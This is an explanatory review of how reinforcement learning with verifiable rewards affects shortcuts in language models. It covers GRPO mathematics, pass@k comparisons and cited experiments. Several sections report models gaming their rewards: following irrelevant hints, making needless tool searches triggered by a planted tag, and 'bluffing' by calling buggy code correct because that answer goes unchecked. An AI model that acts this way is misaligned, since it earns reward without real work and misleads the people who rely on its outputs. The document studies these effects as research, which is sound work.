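# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards remove or amplify a language model's pretrained shortcuts?

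## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what counts as a shortcut

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on tasks, such as sums or coding exercises, that software can mark automatically. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers like the right ones more likely. An older method scores answers with a second model that imitates human preferences; RLVR uses the checking program instead. It suits mathematics and programming best, since a program can compare a number with a known solution or run code against tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also counts checks of citations against retrieved documents as verifiable rewards. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report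 on training open language models, though earlier work had similarly rewarded correct mathematical answers.

A model begins RLVR with habits from pretraining, some of which produce right answers for poor reasons. It may repeat the answer to a well-known test problem without working it out, or agree with whatever number the prompt suggests. Rewarding correct answers could weaken these habits, because they sometimes lead to wrong answers, or strengthen them, because they are usually right.

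### One step of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so sampling from it many times on the same question produces many different answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as "knowledge without behavior" because it has learned a great deal but can do almost nothing with it on command.

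The term is also used more loosely for whatever model a team had before it began reinforcement learning. That model has often gone through instruction tuning, which is training on example answers to requests. Tulu 3, for example, went through instruction tuning and then training on preferences between answers before RLVR. A shortcut in such a model may not come from pretraining. To be sure of its origin, a researcher has to write the pretraining data. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, training small models from scratch on 9 million text games that their own program had played.

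In one training step, a model might sample eight answers to the problem "What is 17 times 24?" Each complete answer, including any reasoning, is called a rollout. A program called the verifier then compares the final answer in each rollout with the stored solution, 408. For school mathematics, the verifier in *Tulu 3* extracted the last number in the rollout and ignored the rest. It gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Many later descriptions, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), use 1 and 0.

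Suppose two of the eight rollouts reach 408. The algorithm then needs a baseline to compare their rewards against. Tulu 3 used PPO, in which a second neural network predicts how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and has become common in RLVR, takes fewer computing resources and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Here the average is 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is 0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for a wrong one. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the spread of rewards within the group.

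The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The method in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so the update does not take into account which part of a correct rollout earned the reward. If one of the two successful rollouts multiplies the numbers and the other recalls the product from a memorised page, both receive the same advantage.

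GRPO and RLVR can each be used without the other. DeepSeekMath trained with GRPO, sampling 64 answers per question, but its rewards came from a learned model, not a verifier.

If all eight rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them, because each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues stress. The rollouts also come from the model itself, so a right-or-wrong reward can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B gave the quotation in 3.5 per cent of samples before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Qwen3-8B never gave it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never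 did after the same kind of training. Rewards for partial progress can loosen this limit, as the same experiments found for a smaller model that began at about half a per cent, but most RLVR uses a right-or-wrong reward with no partial credit.

### What makes an answer a shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts predates RLVR. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail when conditions change. In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their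 positions instead of the shapes themselves. A test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose such a rule, because both contain the misleading pattern.

A language model takes a shortcut when it answers by relying on a feature that often goes with the right answer but does not make it right. The cue is the surface feature of the prompt that triggers the shortcut.

The most familiar shortcut is a memorised test answer. Benchmarks are posted online, so their problems and solutions can end up in the pretraining data, which researchers call contamination. The cue is the wording of the problem. The model can recall the right answer as long as the wording stays the same, but it would fail if the numbers changed slightly, because it has not solved the problem. Tu and colleagues argue for treating scores on contaminated tests as measures of memory rather than evidence of reasoning.

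An irrelevant hint is easier to study because an experimenter can insert it directly. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a model that accepts both images and text to rate the quality of photographs, and added an unverified preliminary rating of either 4.50 or 1.50 to the prompt. The photograph is the same in both cases, so a model that rates it higher after reading 4.50 than after reading 1.50 is following the hint.

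The default action is a kind of shortcut that arises when a model acts in several steps. In the text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a locked chest has a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works four times in five, but in a small share of games the lock has changed and only the hammer will open it. Trying the key first is sensible. With a 5 per cent chance of a changed lock, a perfect reasoner would try the key twice and then switch to the hammer, because after two failures the probability that the lock has changed is 57 per cent. A model takes the shortcut when it ignores the failures and keeps trying the key because it associates chests with keys.

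Habitual answer formats fit the definition of a shortcut least well. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on learned reward models, lists length, formatting patterns and expressions of confidence among the features that such models wrongly treat as signs of quality. An arithmetic verifier doesn't reward a confident tone, but it depends on an answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the text, and a correct result in an unexpected place may get no reward. The Tulu 3 recipe also gave a penalty of 10 to responses that ran on without a proper end. Because format affects whether an answer is marked correct but not the mathematics itself, a model can gain reward by writing answers in the expected form without solving more problems than before.

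Training can strengthen habits that are not shortcuts. Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, often reasons by writing a short program. Clay and colleagues recount from earlier work that this style became more frequent even when the reward carried no information about correctness. But the program usually helps produce the answer, since changing the numbers in the problem changes both the program and its result. The style is a useful pretrained habit, and a rise in its frequency is not evidence either way about shortcuts. The boundary can blur, because a model that wrote code for every question, whether or not it was needed, would have acquired a default action.

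### Four things that can happen to a shortcut

To measure how training affects a model's use of a shortcut, a researcher changes only the cue in a problem and records how much the answer changes. The test must be run on both the base model and the trained one.

Training removes a shortcut if the base model's answer moved with the cue and the trained model's answer no longer does, and amplifies it if the answer moves more than before. Both happened in the image-rating experiment, in two runs that used the same instruction-tuned starting model, algorithm and images. Before training, switching the hint from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the average rating of the same picture by 0.820 points. This shift fell to 0.007 after training on hints that Li and colleagues had shuffled at random, and rose to 1.372 after training in which the high hint went with good pictures about 90 per cent of the time.

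A shortcut is newly learned if the trained model responds to the cue and the base model did not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model that could search the web or run code, and attached a tag resembling a web-index label to all the factual questions in its training set. They then put the tag on school mathematics problems, where searching does not help. The base model almost never searched, with or without the tag. The trained model searched on 40.1 per cent of tagged problems and 0.9 per cent of untagged ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same (83.0 against 84.4 per cent), because a model can run a needless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A verifier that checks only the answer therefore does not penalise the search.

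The remaining possibility is that training masks the shortcut, meaning that average accuracy rises but the model depends on the cue as much as before. This happens if the model improves on problems where it ignores the cue and still follows it on the rest.

A made-up example shows why a benchmark score cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose each of 200 problems has a hint that names an answer, and 180 of the hints are right. One base model copies the hint on 100 problems, chosen without regard to whether the hint is right, and solves 50 of the other 100 by itself. It gets 90 + 50 = 140 answers right, or 70 per cent. Another base model ignores the hints and also solves 70 per cent of the problems. Training raises the score to 80 per cent in every row of the table.

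| Outcome | Answers copied from the hint | Score on the usual test | Score if every hint is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 50% → 0% | 70% → 80% | 25% → 80% |
| Amplified | 50% → 75% | 70% → 80% | 25% → 12.5% |
| Masked | 50% → 50% | 70% → 80% | 25% → 35% |
| Newly learned | 0% → 50% | 70% → 80% | 70% → 35% |

The usual test gives the same result in all four cases. A test in which every hint is wrong is more informative, but it can also mislead, because in the masked case the score rises even though the model copies exactly as often as before training. Only the copying rate shows whether training changed the model's reliance on the shortcut, and it has to be measured both before and after training because the trained models in the masked and newly learned rows are identical.

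A benchmark can lead people to choose the model that relies most on a shortcut. On a version of the image test where high hints mostly accompanied good pictures, Li and colleagues measured how well each model's ratings correlated with the ranking by human judges. The model that followed the hints most closely had the highest correlation, at 0.878, compared with 0.823 for the base model and 0.814 for the model that had stopped following them.

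Direct tests of this kind are fairly recent, and much of the evidence on RLVR is less direct. Mathematical analysis of the update shows what the training rule must do to an existing habit under stated assumptions. Repeated sampling, measured by pass@k, tests whether the base model could already reach the trained model's answers given enough attempts. Re-scoring stored outputs with a different answer extractor separates better formatting from better solving. Some researchers change the reward, making it random or wrong or using a verifier that accepts a shortcut as correct. Some build the pretraining data themselves, and others control whether a surface cue predicts the reward. Altered test problems and measurements inside the network provide evidence about full-sized models, whose pretraining outsiders can seldom examine.

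## What the training rule does to a habit the model already has

Suppose a model answers each problem in one of two ways, using a shortcut with probability p and a careful method with probability 1 − p. The shortcut earns the reward on a fraction a of the training problems, and the careful method on a fraction b. We can then calculate whether training strengthens the shortcut.

### Two competing strategies

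The model's average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Training changes p indirectly, by adjusting the scores that the network turns into probabilities, so the convenient quantity to follow is the log-odds of the shortcut, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A small increase in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. A small increase in p, in turn, changes the average reward by (a − b) times that increase. The product of the two is the slope that training climbs:

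pull on the shortcut = p(1 − p)(a − b)

The sign depends only on a − b, so training weakens a shortcut that sometimes fails only if the careful method earns the reward more often. The factor p(1 − p) scales the speed. It is largest when the model uses the two strategies equally and shrinks towards zero when nearly every rollout uses the same one, because training then has few rollouts of the other strategy for comparison.

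GRPO follows the same rule on average. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that a group of n rollouts changes the log-odds, on average, by n − 1 times this expression if each advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean reward.

The figures in the next table are made up, and the arithmetic comes from no published paper.

| Shortcut used (p) | Shortcut rewarded (a) | Careful method rewarded (b) | Pull on the shortcut | Score before training | Score if the favoured strategy takes over |
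|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | −0.075 | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | +0.050 | 80% | 90% |
| 99% | 60% | 90% | −0.003 | 60.3% | 90% |

In the first row, training removes the shortcut. In the second, it amplifies the shortcut until the model stops using the careful method, though the score still rises to 90 per cent. In the third, the careful method has the same advantage as in the first, but training's push toward it is about 25 times weaker because the model hardly ever tries the careful method. If the success rates and the size of the training steps stay fixed, cutting the shortcut's use from 99 to 90 per cent takes about seven times as long as cutting it from 90 to 50 per cent.

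Small groups make the third case harder still. Each rollout has a chance of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent, of being a successful careful attempt, so only about 7 per cent of groups of eight contain one. Even fewer are useful if the shortcut gives the same answer to a problem every time, as copying a hint does, because a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. A careful success then scores higher than the shortcut only on the 40 per cent of problems where the hint is wrong, which leaves fewer than 3 useful groups in 100.

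Standard GRPO can move the break-even point away from a = b. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step written out in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), and this changes how much each problem counts. For example, if a model copies the hint half the time (p = 50 per cent) and its careful method succeeds 70 per cent of the time on every problem, then with large groups the division lowers the hint's break-even success rate from 70 per cent to about 64 per cent. A shortcut slightly worse than the careful method could therefore still become more common.

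### What two strategies leave out

A real model can choose its strategy by looking at the problem. The pull of +0.050 in the second row is an average. If the shortcut is copying a hint, the pull is +0.075 on the nine problems in ten where the hint is right and −0.175 on the one where it is wrong. The model follows the average and copies more unless it can tell these problems apart, in which case it may learn to copy only the correct hints and solve the other problems itself, for a score of 97 per cent. Training would then have made the shortcut more selective, which a single value of p cannot express.

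Rewarding careful rollouts can also improve the careful method, so b may start below a and later overtake it. But the method improves only if the model keeps using it, and training makes it rarer while b is below a.

Finally, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. A shortcut can spread to problems where it was never rewarded, or fade on problems where it works.

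### Amplifying success without changing the mix

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a more formal treatment of GRPO that tracks only the success rate on each question, not the strategies the model uses. He assumes a reward of 0 or 1, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution of answers. He also omits GRPO's clipping, which caps how much each rollout can contribute to an update and can itself steer training when rewards are random.

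GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a correct rollout the weight √((1 − s)/s) and a wrong one √(s/(1 − s)), where s is the current success rate on the question. At a success rate of 10 per cent, a correct rollout gets a weight of 3 and a wrong one a third, so GRPO mostly reinforces rare successes. At 90 per cent the weights swap, and it mostly punishes rare failures.

Mroueh then solves for the best possible model after each round. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the odds of success after a round equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(s(1 − s)))), where β is the strength of the penalty. The multiplier is always greater than 1, so if the success rate settles, it settles above the starting rate, except that a question with a starting rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Mroueh's proof that the rate settles requires further conditions,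 and in his calculations it fails to settle for some settings.

He tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After one pass through the training problems, the average success rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 21 to 37.5 per cent. Among the few questions whose progress he plotted, those that began at zero hardly moved, as the theory predicts. But with the experiment's penalty of 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, which would take a question from a one-in-a-million success rate to near certainty in a single round. Real training takes small steps and comes nowhere near this optimum, so the experiment supports the direction of the change the theorem predicts more than its size.

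The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the probabilities of all correct answers to a question rise by the same factor. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the distribution that reaches a given success rate while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Ideal training of this kind removes wrong answers but leaves the proportions among the right ones unchanged, including the share that use a shortcut.

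Filtering out wrong answers reduces a shortcut's share of rollouts much less than the two-strategy calculation suggests. Suppose that on one question half of the rollouts use the shortcut and 60 per cent of those are right, while the other half use a careful method and 90 per cent of those are right. Correct shortcut rollouts then make up 30 per cent of all rollouts, and correct careful ones make up 45 per cent. Perfect filtering keeps only these, so the shortcut's share falls from 50 per cent to 30/75, or 40 per cent, whereas the two-strategy rule would drive it to zero.

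The difference comes from what training can adjust. The filter treats each complete answer separately, so it keeps successful shortcut rollouts even when other shortcut rollouts fail. In the two-strategy model, one number controls all use of the shortcut, so each failure counts against every use. A neural network falls between the two because similar rollouts use the same weights, but the network can still distinguish many of them. Training therefore removes an inferior shortcut more thoroughly the more the network treats the shortcut's successful and failed uses as the same behaviour.

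### Whether training can leave the starting model's range

The filter never creates an answer to which the starting model gave zero probability. This rules out little, because a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish exact support, meaning any probability above zero, from practical access, meaning that a correct answer is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. Filtering can make a very unlikely correct answer accessible by raising its probability.

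Finite sampling cannot show that a model is unable to produce an answer. If a model fails a question in all 8,192 samples, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence. So a base model may still be able to use a careful method that never appears in testing, but too rarely for it to turn up in training.

The ideal filter also cannot reduce the expected pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because it never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Wu and colleagues compared real trained models with their starting points. One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, came from long GRPO training of a model already trained on examples of reasoning. Of 3,404 questions, it newly solved 48 and lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once with the same number of samples. Some of this turnover is chance, since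 a rarely solved question may be solved in one set of samples and missed in another, but the trained models they compared lost more questions than they gained in every overall total. Real training must therefore sometimes make correct answers less likely. The comparison covers whole training recipes, so it cannot identify which part is responsible.

### What shared weights add

Real training departs from the filter partly because an update on one question affects others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolate this effect in a model small enough that they can calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and gives two-digit answers to 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their verifier accepts one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one, which makes the wrong answer a marked habit that earns the reward. They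 keep the number of these errors constant and vary how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer.

Wrong answers initially made up about 13 per cent of rewarded answers, and that share would have stayed the same if training were a filter. It fell to 2.5 per cent when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, it ended at 16 per cent on average, a change within the margin of error. The difference between the two conditions was much larger in a version with ordinary GRPO and groups of eight. There, the share fell by 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answers differed and rose by 66 when they were the same.

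Because the problems share the network's weights, each problem that accepts an answer makes it more likely on all of them, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. If only one of 64 problems accepts an answer, training on the other 63 works against it. Li, Pandey and Chen tested this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then had almost no effect.

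They also derive that plain gradient ascent tends to favour habits even without sharing. If two answers to a problem earn the same reward, the one that is already more probable pulls further ahead. A recalled answer that comes out in nearly the same words every time could therefore become more probable relative to careful solutions spread over many wordings, even when both are equally accurate.

The experiment was very different from training a full language model. The researchers planted the wrong answers in the model's initial training, and the answers were only two digits long. The direction of the effect also depended on the step size. At the two largest step sizes with the Adam optimiser, even a wrong answer accepted on a single problem became more common. The evidence that a habit's spread matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold at which it grows.

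### A race between bluffing and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov study what happens when the careful method improves during training. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Testing cannot prove that a function is correct, so the training rule rewards the answer "correct" without a check. On a buggy function, the model can therefore bluff by answering "correct" and always be rewarded, while an honest attempt to find the bug is rewarded only if the counterexample works.

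The comparison of a with b becomes a ratio, the average reward for an honest attempt divided by the reward for a bluff. Under the simple rule, honesty survives if this ratio is above 1. Before reinforcement learning, a coding model with 3 billion parameters gave a valid counterexample in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. With a reward of 0.51 for a valid counterexample and 0.3 for "correct", the ratio is 0.735 × 0.51 / 0.3, or 1.25, so honesty should survive under this rule.

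Their full result also accounts for the influence of other problems. Training rewards the answer "correct" on correct functions, which pushes the model towards the same answer on buggy ones. At the start of training, the ratio must therefore exceed 1 by a margin that depends on the strength of this push. The margin shrinks once the model has settled on the right answer for correct functions. The derivation assumes small training steps, treats the answer as a choice between two options, and replaces the individual influences between problems with an average. It also uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that this division would move the break-even ratio for one of their models from 1 to 0.77.

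They tested the rule in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code and one in which a model could decline to answer school mathematics problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20 per cent honest. Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model had a chance to improve. They showed this with a control lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The two schemes gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for better attempts. The table gives results for one logic-puzzle model and counts a run as surviving if the model ended at least 60 per cent honest.

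| Payoff ratio at the start | Survivors with checked answers | Survivors with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

At a starting ratio of 0.95, the four checked runs first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered. The success rate of their honest attempts rose from 77 per cent to 86 or 87 per cent, which lifted the ratio above 1 before those attempts died out. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the decline in honest attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov built a numerical model of the race and used it to record a prediction for a harder version of the puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They predicted that each checked run had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of winning within 160 steps. None of the three won, but they ended 20 to 47 per cent honest, while the three lottery runs ended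 at almost zero.

In these runs, a rare shortcut also took over quickly. Before reinforcement learning, the model in the table gave the honest verdict on about 99 per cent of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. At a ratio of 0.80, that share was still above 80 per cent after 20 steps, but it was 2 per cent or less after 40. By the two-strategy formula, a bluff that rare should grow slowly at first. The increase in bluffing came largely from training on the other puzzles, where the bluff's verdict was the right answer.

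The coding model had a similar dip even at 1.25. The share of buggy functions it called buggy fell from 66 per cent to almost zero, then climbed back to 39 per cent by step 100. When the training set contained only buggy functions, the dip disappeared and the share reached 92 per cent by step 10, but by step 30 the model also called every correct function buggy.

Raising the reward for honesty has a similar drawback. After 100 steps at a ratio of 3, the two code models labelled only 45 and 52 per cent of correct functions as correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training. An update meant to discourage a shortcut can teach a model the opposite error on problems where the shortcut gave the right answer.

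These models were all small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters), and many conditions away from the break-even point had only one run. The logic and code models had also been fine-tuned on the tasks beforehand, so the experiments show how training changes the balance between two available behaviours, not how it affects a shortcut learned in pretraining.

The model's starting balance between honest and shortcut answers matters as much as the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the puzzle model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to the level that had given a ratio of 0.95 at the start. The model stayed 89 to 99 per cent honest for the next 100 steps. The four runs trained at the lower reward from the beginning each dropped to between 6 and 48 per cent honest before recovering.

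## Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

In practice, training makes right answers to some questions rarer, and a rise in ordinary accuracy (pass@1) can hide these losses. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. At large k, it is supposed to show which problems a model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

### How the ranking can reverse

A model that answers a question correctly with probability s on each attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Suppose a test has five easy questions and five hard ones. The base model solves each easy question in 40 per cent of attempts and each hard one in 2 per cent. After training, the rates are 90 per cent for easy questions and 0.1 per cent for hard ones. These invented figures give the following scores.

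| Attempts per question (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but far less accurate with 256 attempts. Both models then solve every easy question, so the trained model's improvement on those from 40 to 90 per cent no longer affects the comparison, and the result depends on the hard questions. The base model's success rate of 2 per cent on these almost guarantees at least one success in 256 attempts, while the trained model's rate of 0.1 per cent produces one only 23 per cent of the time.

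To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the n includes at least one correct answer. When k equals n, one correct answer is enough for a question to count as solved, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve depends heavily on rare correct answers.

### The sharpening claim

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones, an effect known as sharpening.

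The mathematics experiments compared purely pretrained models with versions that other teams had trained by GRPO or a close variant. The pretrained models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The tests ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. For programming and for mathematics with images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned in some way. The base and trained models received the same prompts, with no worked examples.

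The trained models led with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. One trained model began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but still lost its lead. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

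The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

To see how the curves change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives percentages.

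| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell by two points. Pass@1 on new problems rose only from 25.1 to 28.3 per cent over the same period, so most of the later improvement was limited to the training problems. The model may have been partly learning their answers, though pass@k alone is not enough to confirm this.

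The loss at large k was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the trained model was ahead of the base model at k = 256 after 150 steps (97.2 against 96.2 per cent) and fell behind only with further training. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, all of which beat the base model at k = 256 on MATH500. Three beat it very slightly on the new competition problems. These figures fit the more modest claim that training helps little at large k and begins to hurt if it continues.

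Trained models may solve fewer problems than base models over many attempts because their answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems given enough attempts. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped, but the base model still came out ahead.

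They gave another argument that the trained model's solutions come from the base model. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each model and measured the probability the base model assigned to each token. The trained model's answers resembled those the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a narrow basis for their conclusion that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model.

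### Which questions improve

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, 2025) checked the result independently on smaller models, sampling 256 answers to each question in MATH500. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 60.6 to 74.2 per cent, but pass@256 fell from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent, a difference of one question. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 63.6 per cent and pass@256 stayed at 95.8 per cent.

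These figures confirm that accuracy can rise substantially without any gain at large k. They are much weaker evidence on whether training can extend a model's range. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model had already solved all but 14 of the 500 questions at least once, so even a large expansion of its abilities would barely have shown on this test.

The base model solved 78 questions between 65 and 128 times in 256 attempts each. After training, the model solved 83 per cent of these more than 128 times. The base model solved another 18 questions only one to four times. After training, 11 of these stayed in that range and 3 dropped to zero.

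Kim and colleagues attribute this to the group-based reward. A question with a success rate of 4 in 256 produces a correct rollout in about 12 per cent of groups of eight, so nearly all the updates come from easier questions. Those updates can make the rare correct solutions even less likely.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (ICLR 2026) that base models seem to catch up because pass@k also credits right answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct.

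There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used a second language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. The model checked each solution several times, and the researchers calculated the score under three rules, accepting a solution if at least one check, a majority of checks, or every check approved it. They also inspected some of the model's judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

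The comparison gave Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, matching the earlier pattern. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, which rules out recall of their published solutions. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and the AMC23 competition problems, and absent on Minerva.

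The judge is the weak point of this design, because "at least one" scores magnify rare mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of flawed solutions, a model with 100 flawed attempts that reach the correct answer has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false pass. These errors would mostly help the base model, which produces more such attempts, so they would shrink the gap that Wen and colleagues found. The opposite error is more troubling for their conclusion, because a judge that rejects sound solutions for being terse or untidy could penalise the base model for its style. The study also covers only one pair of models.

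Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and reached a different conclusion. They examined questions that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, where lucky guesses should be most common. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

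Both findings can be true, because a base model may reach many correct answers through bad reasoning and still, given enough attempts, produce a good solution to most of the same problems. The disagreement is about how many hard problems it never solves properly. A hand check of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to six or seven AIME problems cannot settle that for a 32-billion-parameter model.

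Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect training to improve reasoning. Their theorem, which holds for large groups of rollouts, applies the two-strategy rule with flawed reasoning in place of the shortcut. Its key assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. They acknowledge that training may reinforce a pretrained bias when this assumption fails.

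In their own reproduction of the training run, they labelled a training question easy if the base model solved it at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on bad reasoning. The proportion with sound reasoning rose throughout training, but GRPO cannot correct the remaining flaws on a question once every rollout earns the reward.

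### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They write in the abstract that, after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model can find strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team suspected previous work was limited by training on a single subject and by using too few steps for real exploration to begin.

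The same summary notes that ProRL found new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k. Finding a new strategy is therefore not evidence of a wider overall range, and Wu and colleagues' count for a later ProRL model suggests a narrower one. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another trained model, whose developers reported statistically significant gains for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on a recent programming benchmark. The developers suspected that the base model was guessing on older tests.

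### Agents that use tools

Training may have more room to help when a task takes several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that could search a small collection of paragraphs before answering. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with at most T rounds of searching per attempt. T matters because some questions need a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who directed the film.

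The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO on 200 questions. They tested the model before and after training on 100 problems of each type, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five rounds per attempt. The mathematics problems were a control that did not allow searching and was not used in training.

| Type of problem | Solved by starting model | Solved by trained model | Newly solved | Lost |
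|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

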